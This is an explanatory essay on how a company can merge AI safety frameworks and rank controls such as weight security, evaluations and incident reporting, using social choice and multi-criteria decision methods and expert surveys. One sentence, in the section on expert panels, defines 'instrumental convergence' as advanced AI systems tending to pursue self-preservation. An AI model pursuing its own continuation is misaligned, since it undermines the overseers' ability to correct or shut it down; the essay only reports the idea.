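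People use rating scales differently even when they share written instructions. Hochbaum and Moreno-Centeno analysed a student paper competition with 63 judges and a guide that explained every score. One judge gave a paper 4.5 out of 10 for its contribution and ranked it first among the papers they had read, while another gave it 6 but ranked it second. Frameworks share no such guide, and each signatory of the EU Code defines its own risk tiers.

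### Why cycles may be rare

Arrow's unrestricted domain condition requires a method to work for every logically possible combination of rankings. The philosopher Susan Hurley argued that this requirement makes no sense for moral values, since a value can rank given options in only one way. Frameworks are less fixed than values because legislatures and companies revise them. A company therefore needs a method that will still work after the next revision, but not one that works for every possible combination.

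In 1966, Sen found a condition that rules out cycles. In every group of three controls, there must be at least one that no framework ranks first among the three, one that none ranks second, or one that none ranks last. If the rankings meet this condition, and an odd number of frameworks rank the controls without ties, pairwise majority always gives a consistent order. The first example breaks the condition because every control appears in every place.

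Sen's condition often holds when the frameworks differ along one line, such as how technical they are. Weight security is at the technical end, incident reporting is at the procedural end, and evaluations are in between. A framework may favour either end or the middle, but it ranks controls lower the further they are from its favourite. Such rankings are called *single-peaked*, and none of them puts evaluations last. X and Y fit this pattern, but Z puts both ends above the middle. *Notes to Arrow's Theorem* (Morreau, 2025) points out that no other way of lining up the three options makes Condorcet's rankings single-peaked. If Z instead put incident reporting first, evaluations second and weight security last, the majority order would be evaluations, incident reporting, weight security.

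Gordienko and colleagues used this branch of the theory to find out when a set of metrics can produce a consistent ranking of AI models. They considered Sen's condition too technical to interpret for benchmarks, so they tested three clearer ones: single-peakedness, *group separability* and near-agreement. Group separability means that any set of models can be split into two groups so that every metric ranks one whole group above the other, though metrics may differ on which group ranks higher. Near-agreement means that no two metrics disagree about the order of more than one pair of models.

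The researchers did find cycles. In formal logic, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4, each by two metrics to one. Among accuracy and efficiency metrics, they found at least one such cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects. But across 198,702 sets of rankings from different combinations of models and metrics, the majority was consistent in 93.65%, compared with 66.64% for random rankings of the same size.

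The results depended heavily on how different the metrics were. The majority was always consistent with three measures of accuracy, but 80.84% of the time with one measure of accuracy and two of efficiency. In separate data from OpenML, only 40 of 80 datasets gave a consistent ranking.

The American state laws resemble the three measures of accuracy because their texts have much in common. If they ranked controls, those rankings would probably not form a cycle. Adding ISO/IEC 42001, which concerns how an organisation runs, would be more like adding a measure of speed. We can't use the benchmark figures to estimate how likely a cycle is among frameworks, because frameworks don't yet publish rankings to test.

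A company could still follow the procedure that Gordienko and colleagues recommend. It would first check whether the majorities form a consistent order. If not, it would look for a control that beats every other one. If there is none, it would look for the smallest group of controls that all beat everything outside the group. It could then start with that group and choose within it on other grounds, such as cost. In the first example, the group contains all three controls, so the procedure does not help.

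### Linked yes-or-no questions

Majorities can contradict each other even when nobody ranks anything. Suppose a release must wait if the model is dangerous and its safeguards are weak, and can go ahead otherwise. Framework X's criteria classify the model as dangerous but its safeguards as adequate, and Y's classify the model as harmless but its safeguards as weak, so both allow the release. Z's criteria classify the model as dangerous and its safeguards as weak, so the release must wait. Two of the three frameworks then count the model as dangerous and two count the safeguards as weak, yet two allow the release. *A General Method for Deciding about Logically Constrained Issues* (Camps, Mora and Saumell, 2010) describes the same problem in a jury, where it is called the *doctrinal paradox*. The study of such cases is called *judgment aggregation*. A company can follow the majority on the two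 reasons or on the conclusion, but it needs an argument for either choice. If Z is binding law, the release must wait regardless of any vote.

The same thing can happen to a crosswalk. Suppose three experts sort requirements A, B and C into groups that call for the same control. One groups A with B, another groups B with C, and the third puts all three together. Two of the three experts match A with B, and two match B with C, but only one matches A with C, so a company that decided each match by majority would get a contradictory table. Camps and colleagues propose a method that always gives consistent decisions, but it lets opinions on one question affect the answer to another. For a crosswalk, it may be better to ask the experts why they disagree, since the texts might settle the matter.

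### Copied frameworks

A legislature that copies another's framework also adds a vote without adding any evidence about risk, and that vote can break a tie. If another state adopts X's ranking word for word, X's order has only four disagreements with the four frameworks, while every other order has at least six, so X's order becomes the unique Kemeny ranking. The Borda count gives the same order, with five points for weight security, four for evaluations and three for incident reporting.

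Frameworks borrow from one another, as the shared wording of the three state laws shows, so counting each document separately counts some sources several times.

Another of Condorcet's results, the *jury theorem*, shows why independence matters. If each framework had a 60% chance of ordering two controls correctly, and they erred independently, a majority vote of three frameworks would be right about 65% of the time, and a majority vote of 101 about 98%. If all 101 were copies of one text, their majority would still be right 60% of the time.

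A near-copy of another framework should count for less than a framework written from scratch, but it should still count for something, because a legislature may examine a text carefully before adopting it. New York adopted California's definition of an incident but set a shorter deadline. Its legislators made a separate judgement about the deadline, and by keeping the definition they showed at least that they found nothing in it they felt they had to change.

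Voting theorists have studied protection against copies, or *clones*, of both candidates and voters. Methods that resist clones of candidates help when someone splits one control into several near-identical ones. They don't help when someone copies a framework. For that, Berriaud, Wangsutthitham and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Breaking the Illusion of Artificial Consensus*, offer a way of sharing influence among similar items, designed mainly for social media posts. In the simplest case, each group of exact copies gets an equal share and divides it among its members:

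weight of a framework = 1 / (number of groups × number of frameworks in its group)

In the example, X and its copy get a sixth each, while Y and Z get a third each. The three-way tie returns.

Most real frameworks are near-copies, and it isn't obvious how similar two texts must be to be grouped together. Berriaud and colleagues calculate the weights at every cut-off within a range and average them, instead of choosing a single cut-off. Suppose that on a scale from 0 to 1, SB 53 and the RAISE Act are 0.2 apart and the EU Code is 0.8 from both. At cut-offs below 0.2 each text is its own group, and at 0.8 or above all three form one group, so in both cases each gets a third of the weight. In between, the two American laws share half the weight and the Code gets the other half. Averaged over the whole scale, each American law gets about 28% and the Code about 43%. However many states enacted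 near-copies of SB 53, they could add only a limited amount to the American share.

The company still has to choose the measure of distance, which the researchers deliberately leave open. It would be better to compare the wording of the texts and the history of their drafting than the rankings themselves. Comparing rankings would be a mistake because two groups of drafters who independently reached the same ranking would look like copies and lose influence, although independent agreement is what makes a majority worth following. Someone could check the wording and history, but turning them into a number between 0 and 1 would take judgement.

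### Weights for frameworks

Removing the effect of copies doesn't make the remaining frameworks equally reliable. The method of Berriaud and colleagues ignores quality, so a carelessly written framework gets a large share of the weight if it resembles nothing else. *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* (Berriaud and Wattenhofer, 2025), an earlier paper on combining AI benchmarks, points out that benchmark tasks, unlike citizens, have no right to equal treatment, and that designers typically choose the weights arbitrarily. A company merging frameworks could do better by giving more weight to those whose drafters consulted relevant experts or tested their assumptions, provided it sets the weights before seeing the results.

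Weighting the frameworks is of limited help against a cycle. In the first example, every majority consists of two frameworks against one. As long as no framework has half the total weight, any two of them outweigh the third, and the cycle remains. If one framework has more than half, its ranking decides every comparison, which makes it a dictator in the social choice sense.

Weighted versions of Kemeny's method always find an order with the least disagreement, but a small change in the weights can change which order that is. With weights of 34% for X and 33% each for Y and Z, the result is X's order, which puts weight security first. If the company moves one percentage point from X to Y, the result is Y's order, which puts weight security last.

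## Scoring controls against weighted criteria

A ranking shows which of two controls comes first but not by how much. If a company scores its controls instead, a large advantage on one criterion can outweigh a small disadvantage on another. Because scores show strength of preference, they can avoid the limits of Arrow's theorem, as grades can. According to Hochbaum and Moreno-Centeno, the decision analyst Ralph Keeney proved in 1976 that averaging scores satisfies Arrow's conditions.

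*Multi-criteria decision analysis* (MCDA) is a family of methods for comparing options on several criteria, usually with scores and weights. A score has to mean the same thing wherever it appears. Combining scores on different criteria also requires weights, because there is no natural way to convert a cut in expected deaths into a cut in expected fines.

### A weighted sum

Suppose a company must secure its model weights and report incidents, and has money to improve one of these beyond the legal minimum. It scores each improvement from 0 to 10 on how much it would reduce risk, and again on how much it would reduce legal exposure (expected fines).

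| Control | Risk reduction | Reduction in legal exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Weight security | 9 | 3 |
| Incident reporting | 4 | 8 |

If risk reduction has a weight of w and legal exposure has the rest, the totals are:

Weight security: 9w + 3(1 − w) = 3 + 6w

Incident reporting: 4w + 8(1 − w) = 8 − 4w

The two totals are equal when w is 0.5. At 0.6, model weight security leads by 6.6 to 5.6, and at 0.4, incident reporting leads by 6.4 to 5.4. The company's assessment of each control stays the same, so the change in order comes entirely from w.

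*Sensitivity analysis* checks how far an input can move before the result changes. A company that is sure risk reduction should get at least 0.7 of the weight doesn't need a more exact figure, but a company that can only say "about half" has no basis for choosing between these two controls. The scores need the same check. If incident reporting should score 5 for risk reduction instead of 4, the crossing point moves from 0.5 to about 0.56, and a company with a weight of 0.52 has to reverse the order of the two controls.

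### What a weight measures

People need to know the amounts involved before they can usefully say which criterion is more important, a question they often use to set weights. A tiny reduction in risk, for example, may be worth less than avoiding a ruinous fine.

Schoner (1991) concludes in *Relative Priority Shifts and Rank Reversals in AHP* that weights are scaling factors that convert different scores to common units, and that the abstract question of which criterion matters more has no answer. In Schoner's example, one house has a location worth 20 units and a size worth 5, so location seems four times as important as size. Another house has a poor location worth 4 and a size worth 10, which makes size look 2.5 times as important as location.

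*Swing weighting* replaces that question with one about amounts. The company first defines the worst and best level of each criterion. It imagines a control at the worst level on everything and asks which criterion it would most like to raise to the best level. It gives that swing 100 points, gives the others points in proportion, and divides each score by the total to get the weights.

For example, a score of 10 might mean $10 million less in expected fines on the legal scale, and half the chance that someone steals the model weights on the risk scale. If the company values that reduction in risk two-thirds as much as the reduction in fines, the criteria weights are 0.4 for risk and 0.6 for legal exposure, and incident reporting comes first.

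Now suppose the company stretches the legal scale so that 10 means $20 million. The legal scores halve to 1.5 and 4, although neither control has changed. With the old weights, weight security would lead by 4.5 to 4.0. But a weight depends on the range of its scale, and the legal swing is now worth twice as much, so the correct weights are 0.25 and 0.75. With those weights, incident reporting still leads, by 4.0 to about 3.4.

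Swing weighting produces a statement that people can dispute, though it doesn't supply a reason for the weights. In this case, the statement is that saving $10 million in fines is worth more than halving the chance of theft. A safety team would probably object to that, but would find it much harder to object to "legal: 0.6".

### The analytic hierarchy process

The mathematician Thomas Saaty developed the *analytic hierarchy process* (AHP) in the 1970s, and it has become one of the most popular methods of multi-criteria decision analysis (MCDA). *Multi-Criteria Decision-Making* (2025), a textbook chapter, describes the method's hierarchy, with the goal at the top, the criteria in the middle and the options at the bottom.

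1. People compare the criteria in pairs on a scale from 1 (equal) through 3 (moderately more important) to 9 (extremely more important). If security rates 3 against cost, cost rates 1/3 against security.
2. A calculation turns the table of comparisons, C, into a list of weights, w. Saaty's version solves Cw = λw, where λ is the table's largest eigenvalue.
3. People compare the options in pairs under each criterion, and the same calculation gives each option a share, with the shares adding up to one.
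4. Each option's total is the sum of its shares multiplied by the weights.

The comparisons also reveal contradictions. If A is twice as good as B and B is three times as good as C, A should be six times as good as C. The *consistency ratio* measures how contradictory the table is relative to randomly filled tables, and users usually accept a ratio below 10%.

AHP is convenient because most people find it easier to compare two things than to score one. But step 1 normally involves asking how important the criteria are in the abstract, which is the question Schoner rejects. The arithmetic also works regardless of who or what makes the comparisons. *LLM-Assisted AHP for Explainable Cyber Range Evaluation* (2025) used a language model in place of experts to compare ten criteria for judging simulated networks for security training, because consulting a large panel takes time and effort. Such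 weights may be perfectly consistent without reflecting the views of anyone responsible for the decision.

Turning words into numbers can also introduce an arbitrary choice. In *On Intensity of Preference Rank Reversal in the AHP*, Mazurek and Calvo (2025) examined a NASA exercise in which astronauts compared 20 features of a space habitat in pairs, marking only which one mattered more or that the two tied. NASA's manual counted "more important" as 2. When Mazurek and Calvo ranked six of the features using that value, trash removal came just above a room table, even though the astronauts had preferred the table when comparing the two directly. When they counted the same marks as 6, the table moved ahead.

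With NASA's number, the consistency ratio was 8%, too low to signal the problem. Mazurek and Calvo prove that the problem cannot occur with another calculation, which multiplies the n numbers in each row of the comparison matrix and takes the nth root. In the NASA example, this calculation ties the table with trash removal for every value they tried.

### How a copy can change the order

In 1983, Belton and Gear showed that adding a copy of one option can reverse AHP's ranking of two existing options. *Interactive consistency correction in the analytic hierarchy process to preserve ranks* (Ishizaka and Siraj, 2020) gives a version of this reversal that uses direct scores on three equally weighted criteria.

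| Option | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Criterion 3 | Total before the copy | Total after the copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 9 | 8 | 0.451 | 0.365 |
| B | 9 | 1 | 9 | 0.470 | 0.289 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.079 | 0.057 |
| Copy of B | 9 | 1 | 9 | – | 0.289 |

Each score is divided by its column's total. Before the copy is added, A has 1/11 of the first column, 9/11 of the second and 8/18 of the third, for an average of 0.451. The copy raises the first column's total from 11 to 20 but the second's only from 11 to 12. A point on criterion 1, where B is strong, loses almost half its value, while a point on criterion 2, where A is strong, keeps most of it. Adding the copy has in effect changed the scales without adjusting the weights, which is the same mistake as in the example of the stretched legal scale.

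A merged list of controls could easily contain such copies. If a crosswalk fails to match the security duties in SB 53 and the EU Code, "protect the model weights" might appear twice, and both entries could rank below a control that the single entry had outranked. Adding an option that isn't an exact copy can also change the ranking. In one of Schoner's examples, two options tie until someone adds a third that is worse than the second on one criterion and equal on the other. The first option then leads the second by 23 to 21.

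In *Rank from Comparisons and from Ratings in the Analytic Hierarchy/Network Processes*, Saaty replies that adding a copy of an option can be a good reason to change the ranking. A woman who likes two hats almost equally learns that the shop has many copies of her favourite, so she buys the other. If she were choosing between computers, the copies wouldn't change her choice. Saaty concludes that the person deciding, not a general law, should settle whether the number of copies matters.

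The hat example is fair, but it doesn't justify the reversal for controls. Duplicating a control usually adds little, which is a reason to put the second copy near the bottom of the list, but not to move the first copy below an unrelated control. Schoner adds that if scarcity matters, it should be its own criterion.

Schoner also offers a way to recognise a legitimate reversal, which is that it lasts even after the new option is withdrawn, because that option carried information. Suppose a diner who doubts the chef orders steak as the safer choice. On hearing that the kitchen also serves frogs' legs, the diner decides that the chef must be good and switches to salmon, and still wants salmon if the frogs' legs run out. Similarly, a company might rethink its security scores after someone proposes vetting staff, and keep the new scores even if it rejects the proposal. In the Belton–Gear example,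 by contrast, B returns to first place as soon as the copy is removed. *Some Comments on Saaty's AHP* takes the middle position that reversals don't invalidate the method but do make it necessary to identify the situations it suits.

Belton and Gear proposed dividing each score by the best score on that criterion instead of the column total. Adding a copy of an existing option then changes no scores, but adding an option that beats the best score on a criterion can still reorder the others. In Saaty's example, A leads B by 0.75 to 0.67 until a third option is added that is twice as efficient as A. Dividing by the new best score lowers the efficiency scores of A and B, and B moves ahead by 0.58 to 0.50. A stays ahead if the old best remains the standard and the new option scores 2 on a scale that previously stopped at 1.

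The general remedy is to define which outcomes score a 0 and a 10 before seeing the list. In the Belton–Gear example, the unscaled scores add up to 19 for B and 18 for A, and adding copies of an option doesn't change those totals. Fixed scales suit a register of controls particularly well because legislators will keep adding to it.

Even fixed scales need weights chosen for those scales. Peng, Liu and colleagues (2025), who defend Saaty's original approach, show that a later repair by Belton and Gear can also reverse the ranking. The repair gives the criteria equal weights for the first option considered, then adjusts the weights as other options are added. In their example, starting with option A puts option B ahead by 67 to 63, but starting with B puts A ahead by 28 to 18. The results differ because equal weights treat the starting option's results on each criterion as equally valuable.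 A company therefore has to decide which option's results it considers equally valuable across the criteria.

Multiplying scores instead of adding them keeps the ranking the same when a criterion is rescaled, but it favors controls with balanced scores. When all criteria are weighted equally, adding gives weight security and incident reporting 12 points each, while multiplying puts incident reporting ahead by 32 to 27. Multiplying would also put a control that scored zero for legal exposure last, however many lives it might save, which is hard to justify.

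### Methods that can leave two controls unranked

*Outranking* methods compare options in pairs and don't always let a gain on one criterion make up for a loss on another. The best known are ELECTRE and PROMETHEE.

In a simple version of ELECTRE, one control outranks another if it is at least as good on criteria that carry enough of the weight, say 0.6, and is not worse by more than a set margin, say four points, on any other criterion. If risk reduction carries 0.7 of the weight, weight security meets the first condition against incident reporting but fails the second, because it is five points worse on legal exposure. Incident reporting fails the first condition because it is better only on legal exposure, which carries 0.3 of the weight. Neither control outranks the other, so ELECTRE treats them as incomparable, whereas a weighted sum would put weight security ahead by 7.2 to 5.2.

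PROMETHEE gives each control two scores, one for how strongly it beats the others across the weighted criteria and one for how strongly the others beat it. PROMETHEE I ranks one control above another only if neither score favours the other control. PROMETHEE II subtracts the second score from the first, which gives a complete ranking.

Leaving a pair unranked can be more honest than ordering it based on a doubtful weight. But the thresholds also need justification, because weight security would outrank incident reporting if the company allowed a margin of six points instead of four. The company might base a defensible margin on a legal consequence that no reduction in risk could offset, such as losing the right to sell the model in Europe.

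Outranking methods don't prevent reversals either. Wang and Triantaphyllou (2008) found that two of them, ELECTRE II and III, sometimes rank a different option first after a lower-ranked option is replaced with a worse one. Hochbaum and Moreno-Centeno note that these methods in some sense turn scores back into rankings, which reintroduces some of the difficulties of combining rankings.

### Trying every admissible weight

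A company that can't agree on exact weights may still agree on limits for them. *Stochastic multicriteria acceptability analysis* draws many sets of weights from within those limits and reports how often each option ranks first, second and so on.

If every weight for risk reduction from 0 to 1 is equally likely, weight security and incident reporting each come first half the time. If the company agrees that this weight should be between 0.4 and 0.8, weight security comes first 75% of the time. We can then add model evaluations, which score 7 for risk reduction and 6 for legal exposure.

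| Control | First, weights from 0 to 1 | First, weights from 0.3 to 0.7 | Last, weights from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight security | 40% | 25% | 50% |
| Evaluations | 20% | 50% | 0% |
| Incident reporting | 40% | 25% | 50% |

When any weights are possible, evaluations come first least often but never come last, so someone who expects the weights to remain in dispute could reasonably start with evaluations. Under the narrower limits, evaluations come first most often, so the limits need to be justified, as does the assumption that every weight within them is equally likely. Each percentage is the share of possible weightings that put a control first, not the chance that it is the best control. Counting first places can also penalise duplicates, because two nearly identical security controls might split the 40% that model-weight security gets as a single control.

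### Software flaws and bacteria

Security teams rank software flaws because they can't fix them all at once. *Perspectives on risk prioritization of data center vulnerabilities* (Grisci, Kuhn and colleagues, 2022) reviews ranking methods for data centres but runs no experiments and produces no ranking. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System, the industry standard, gives each flaw a severity from 0 to 10, which users can adjust for their own systems. The review warns that such scores are a limited guide to whether attackers will exploit a flaw, and that a single combined metric can miss changes in context or in what users need. It recommends *multi-objective optimisation*, which produces a set of good rankings with different trade-offs for the user to choose from.

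One method in the review estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw within twelve months of its disclosure, and analysts can later check whether they did. AI developers have far less opportunity to check their scores because there is no long record of stolen frontier models or of biological attacks that used AI.

Public health has better data than AI safety but similar problems of comparison. In 2017, the World Health Organization used multi-criteria decision analysis (MCDA) to decide which antibiotic-resistant bacteria most needed research into new drugs. It scored 20 species, with 25 patterns of resistance, on ten criteria that included mortality, transmissibility and the number of drugs in development, and it used a survey of 70 experts to set the weights. The published list has three tiers (critical, high and medium), which are detailed enough for a funder deciding where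 to concentrate research.

### What expert ratings can supply

For AI controls, most scores would have to come from expert surveys, such as the 2024 one by Uuk and colleagues. Depending on the type of risk, 51 to 84% of the experts agreed that filtering a model's inputs and outputs would be effective, compared with 66 to 75% for whistleblower protections. Filtering had more support for at least one type of risk and less for another, so a company needs to weight the risks before it can rank the two measures. Feasibility didn't help rank them, because at least 91% of the experts considered each of the 27 measures in the survey technically feasible.

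O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) published an explicit ranking in *Expert Survey*, though of research areas rather than controls. They invited 515 researchers, and 53 rated at least one of 105 areas. Participants rated importance (whether solving the problem would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm) and tractability (whether $10 million over two years would bring measurable progress) from 1 to 5. Each area's score was its average importance multiplied by its average tractability.

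The top-ranked area, how new abilities emerge as models grow, scored 21.25. Only three people rated its importance, and all gave it a perfect 5. If a fourth had given it a 4, its total would have fallen to 20.19, below evaluations for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks at 20.22, so O'Brien and colleagues are right to call the results directional.

Several kinds of security work, including access control and the management of keys that protect model weights, were rated highly important but not tractable for a funder with $10 million. A developer with billions of dollars would need new tractability ratings for its own budget, and could reach a different order from the same importance ratings.

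The largest recent study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked experts for probabilities in three rounds between September and November 2025. The experts saw each other's ratings and reasons and could revise their own. They put the chance of a catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities by 2030 at 21.5% if governments and companies took no further measures, and at 12% if they took "pragmatic" ones. For competitive races between developers, their estimate fell from about 17% to 7%.

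These numbers could help a company weight its risks, but they don't show which control to adopt. The study left "pragmatic" measures undefined, so each expert may have imagined a different set. It calls for a separate study of how effective and tractable individual mitigations are.

Forecasts about specific measures are closer to what a company needs. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters estimated the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models gained certain abilities. *Forecasting Biosecurity Risks from LLMs*, a summary of the research, reports that the experts' forecasts fell close to the original level when they assumed measures that included safeguards on AI models and mandatory screening of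 orders for synthetic DNA and RNA.

A fall from 1.5% to about 0.3% would avert roughly 1,200 expected deaths a year. A company could compare that figure with another control's effect without inventing a scale. But the estimate covers a package of measures that includes screening DNA orders, which an AI developer doesn't control. To score its own safeguards, the developer would need forecasts with and without each one.

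Knowing a subject well doesn't guarantee good forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* compared earlier predictions with the results of a randomised trial of how much language models help people with laboratory work. Superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, did better than the biosecurity and virology experts. One trial can't settle who is better at judging security or incident reporting, but it is a good reason to include both groups and track their accuracy.

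The choice of panel also matters because experts disagree about whether AI can be controlled. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found two camps, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and one that sees it as an uncontrollable agent. Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that advanced systems with different goals will tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation. A panel drawn mostly from one camp could score measures against loss of control quite differently from a panel drawn mostly from the other, and averaging the two camps' scores would hide the disagreement.

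Even a well-chosen panel of forecasters can't settle how bad one kind of harm is compared with another. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* rates more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses and the global collapse of democracy all as "catastrophic". It acknowledges that these may not be equally bad, and that a lasting authoritarian regime might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths. Evidence can improve estimates of how likely each outcome is, but deciding how many deaths are as bad as the loss of democracy is a value judgment, on which the forecasters have no more authority than the people who would live with the result.

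## Keeping only the comparisons that are agreed

A company that can't say whether a mass-casualty attack is worse than a lasting loss of democracy may still be sure that it should write its safety policy before it hires someone to audit it. It can keep the comparisons it has reasons for and leave the other pairs of controls unranked, which gives a *partial order*. Rodemann and Blocher (2024), in *Partial Rankings of Optimizers*, set out the standard definition. A relation such as "at least as high as" is a partial order if

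- every item is at least as high as itself,
- two different items are never each at least as high as the other, and
- whenever A is at least as high as B, and B as C, A is at least as high as C.

A complete ranking without ties also meets these conditions, and it places one item of every pair above the other. A partial order can leave some pairs unranked, but it can't contain a cycle.

Rodemann and Blocher compared three algorithms for training neural networks on eight tasks. They measured how low an error each algorithm reached in a fixed time and how quickly it reached a given error. If one algorithm was better on one measure and worse on the other, they left the pair unranked for that task instead of averaging the results.

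### Best and unbeaten

Sen (2016), in *Reason and Justice*, argues that such a gap can be the right answer, though many people would regard it as unfinished work. An option is *optimal* if it is at least as good as every other option, and *maximal* if no other option is better. Every optimal option is therefore maximal, but some maximal options may not be optimal.

In Sen's example, a man can stop terrorists from destroying the historic city of Nineveh, which would kill nobody, or from killing a thousand people elsewhere, but he can't do both. After careful thought he may conclude that neither choice is at least as good as the other. He can still rank both above allowing the destruction of all of Iraq. Saving the city and saving the people are both maximal, but neither is optimal, and he can reasonably choose either.

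Anyone who insists that one of two unranked options must be at least as good as the other needs a better argument than the convenience of a complete ranking. Sen also distinguishes unranked options from options that lack a common unit. A person who loves bananas and hates apples can easily choose between them, although no scale measures both fruits. Likewise, a company can rank a control that prevents many deaths above one that prevents a few complaints without converting complaints into deaths.

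A company can test whether two unranked controls are tied by slightly improving one of them. If they are tied, an extra €1,000 of benefit should put that one ahead. If the company still can't choose, they were not tied.

Sen calls a gap *tentative* if more information or thought could close it, and *assertive* if it would remain. A company that can't rank weight security against model evaluations may only need to find out how easily an intruder could reach the weights. But it may have to act before it knows, which *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (Sen, 1997) calls "decisional inescapability". Buridan's ass, the donkey that starved because it couldn't tell which of two haystacks was better, should have eaten either one rather than starve.

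### Five controls, three rankings

Suppose three frameworks each rank five controls in the order a company should put them in place. The controls are a published safety policy with risk thresholds (F, for framework), evaluations (E), weight security (W), incident reporting (R) and an outside audit (T). The rankings are invented.

| Framework | Order |
|---|---|
| X | F, E, W, R, T |
| Y | E, F, R, W, T |
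| Z | F, W, E, R, T |

Five controls make ten pairs, and all three frameworks agree on the order of seven. The policy comes before weight security, incident reporting and the audit. Evaluations come before incident reporting and the audit, and weight security and incident reporting come before the audit. The frameworks disagree about the order of the policy and evaluations, of evaluations and weight security, and of weight security and incident reporting.

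There are 120 ways to order five controls, and only five of them respect the seven agreed comparisons:

- F, E, W, R, T
- F, E, R, W, T
- F, W, E, R, T
- E, F, W, R, T
- E, F, R, W, T

All five frameworks put the audit last. The policy and the evaluations are both maximal, since no control comes before either of them in all five, but neither is optimal.

Now suppose that evaluations need the published thresholds first. This removes the two orders that begin with E and leaves three. The policy comes first in all three, which differ only in whether weight security goes before evaluations, between evaluations and incident reporting, or after both.

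The company could also have followed the majority on each disputed pair. Two of the three frameworks put F before E, E before W and W before R, which gives X's order. This is also the Kemeny ranking. But each majority depends on a single framework, and if a legislature copied Y, two of the three majorities would become ties. The seven agreed comparisons would not change. They also stay the same when a name changes, a requirement is split or a control is added. There are no scores to rescale, so keeping only the agreed comparisons passes all five tests for arbitrary choices.

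### Why every framework gets a veto

*Arrow's theorem with social quasi-orderings* (Weymark, 1984) drops Arrow's demand that the result rank every pair, but still requires the result to be transitive. The alternatives to requiring complete agreement are limited if a method must also meet Arrow's conditions of unrestricted domain and independence, treat all the frameworks alike, and put A above B whenever no framework puts B higher and at least one puts A higher.

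Exactly one method does all this. It ranks A at least as high as B when every framework does, and leaves the pair unranked when two frameworks put them in opposite orders. The main part of the proof shows why a single framework must be able to veto a ranking that the others agree on.

1. All the frameworks together can decide any pair. Take the smallest group whose agreement always decides, whatever the other frameworks contain.
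2. Suppose some members of this group, but not all, rank evaluations above weight security, and the merged list nevertheless puts weight security level with evaluations or higher. That result can't depend on incident reporting, so we may place incident reporting anywhere. Put it between the other two controls for the members that prefer evaluations, last for the rest of the group, and above weight security in every framework outside the group.
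3. The whole group now ranks evaluations above incident reporting, so the merged list does too. Weight security is at least level with evaluations, so it also comes above incident reporting.
4. But only the rest of the group ranks weight security above incident reporting. Those frameworks have overruled all the others on this pair, and Weymark shows that a set of frameworks able to do this for one pair can do it for every pair. The smallest group would then contain a smaller one, a contradiction.

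Each member of the group can therefore block a comparison. If the method treats all frameworks alike, the group contains all of them.

A company can order more of the controls by requiring fewer frameworks to agree, as long as it has a reason to exclude the others. In the example, removing Y leaves only one disputed pair and two possible orders. Removing X changes nothing, because Y and Z disagree about all three disputed pairs. If Y is a guide for companies that only resell other firms' models, its low ranking of weight security has little bearing on a developer that holds its own weights. That developer would have a good reason to exclude Y from comparisons involving weight security.

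### Dependencies and deadlines

We don't need a vote to decide which of two controls comes first when one depends on the other. Under the Illinois law, for example, an auditor checks whether a company followed its published policy, so the company needs a policy before the audit.

In a draft of the fourth revision of its catalogue of security controls for federal systems, NIST gave each baseline control a priority code. Agencies put P1 controls in place first, then P2, then P3, so that the controls others depend on are ready early. The codes set only the order of implementation, not which controls to select. When users of a later revision asked for a guide to the most important controls, NIST (2020) replied that each organisation selects controls through a risk-based process, based on factors including its risk tolerance, its mission and the threats it faces. NIST also answered a question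 about whether to assess privacy or security controls first, saying that the order may not matter if their objectives are independent.

A claimed dependency between controls may be a policy preference. For example, a team can run evaluations without thresholds, but it needs them to tell whether the model has passed, even if they stay private. The reason to publish them before the evaluations is that a company could otherwise adjust them to fit the results. This is a strong reason, but the company should record it as a policy preference, not a technical dependency.

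Deadlines work differently because they set when a task must end, not which tasks must come before it. Whether a deadline settles the order of two controls depends on how long the work takes. Suppose one team does the work in the five-control example, one task at a time, and the audit comes a year later.

| Control | Weeks of work | Legal deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Published policy | 1 | None |
| Evaluations | 4 | None |
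| Incident reporting | 3 | End of week 10 |
| Weight security | 20 | None |

If the team does the policy, evaluations and incident reporting in that order, it finishes all three in week 8. If weight security comes before incident reporting, the reporting procedure isn't ready until at least week 24. Of the three remaining orders, only F, E, R, W, T meets the deadline, so the company has a complete sequence without having assigned a weight to anything.

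That sequence contradicts two of the three frameworks, which put weight security before incident reporting. It also delays full protection of the weights from week 25 to week 28. If theft is a serious danger, the company should hire a second team or restrict access to the weights in the meantime. Fourth place does not mean that weight security matters less, and the company should not cut it when money runs short.

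Legal deadlines can also override unanimous advice. All three frameworks recommend finishing evaluations before starting on incident reporting, but with a deadline at the end of week 7, the team would no longer have time to follow that order.

A company can check whether its deadlines are feasible by scheduling the tasks in deadline order. If one team does the tasks one at a time and some order meets all the deadlines, deadline order does too. Suppose a schedule meets every deadline but puts one task just before another that is due earlier. If the two are swapped, the task due earlier finishes sooner. The other finishes when the pair used to finish, which was soon enough for the earlier deadline and therefore for its own. Repeating such swaps produces deadline order. If the deadlines are loose, many other orders will also meet them, and the company needs some other reason to choose one.

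### The fewest controls

A company has to choose its controls before it puts them in order, and one natural aim is to meet every requirement with as few controls as possible. Computer scientists call this the *set cover* problem. Suppose there are six requirements and three available controls.

| Control | Requirements it meets |
|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| B | 1, 3, 5 |
| C | 2, 4, 6 |

B and C alone meet all six requirements, but the company ends up with three controls if it starts with the control that meets the most requirements and then keeps adding whichever meets the most of those left. It takes A first, which leaves requirements 5 and 6, and then needs B for one and C for the other.

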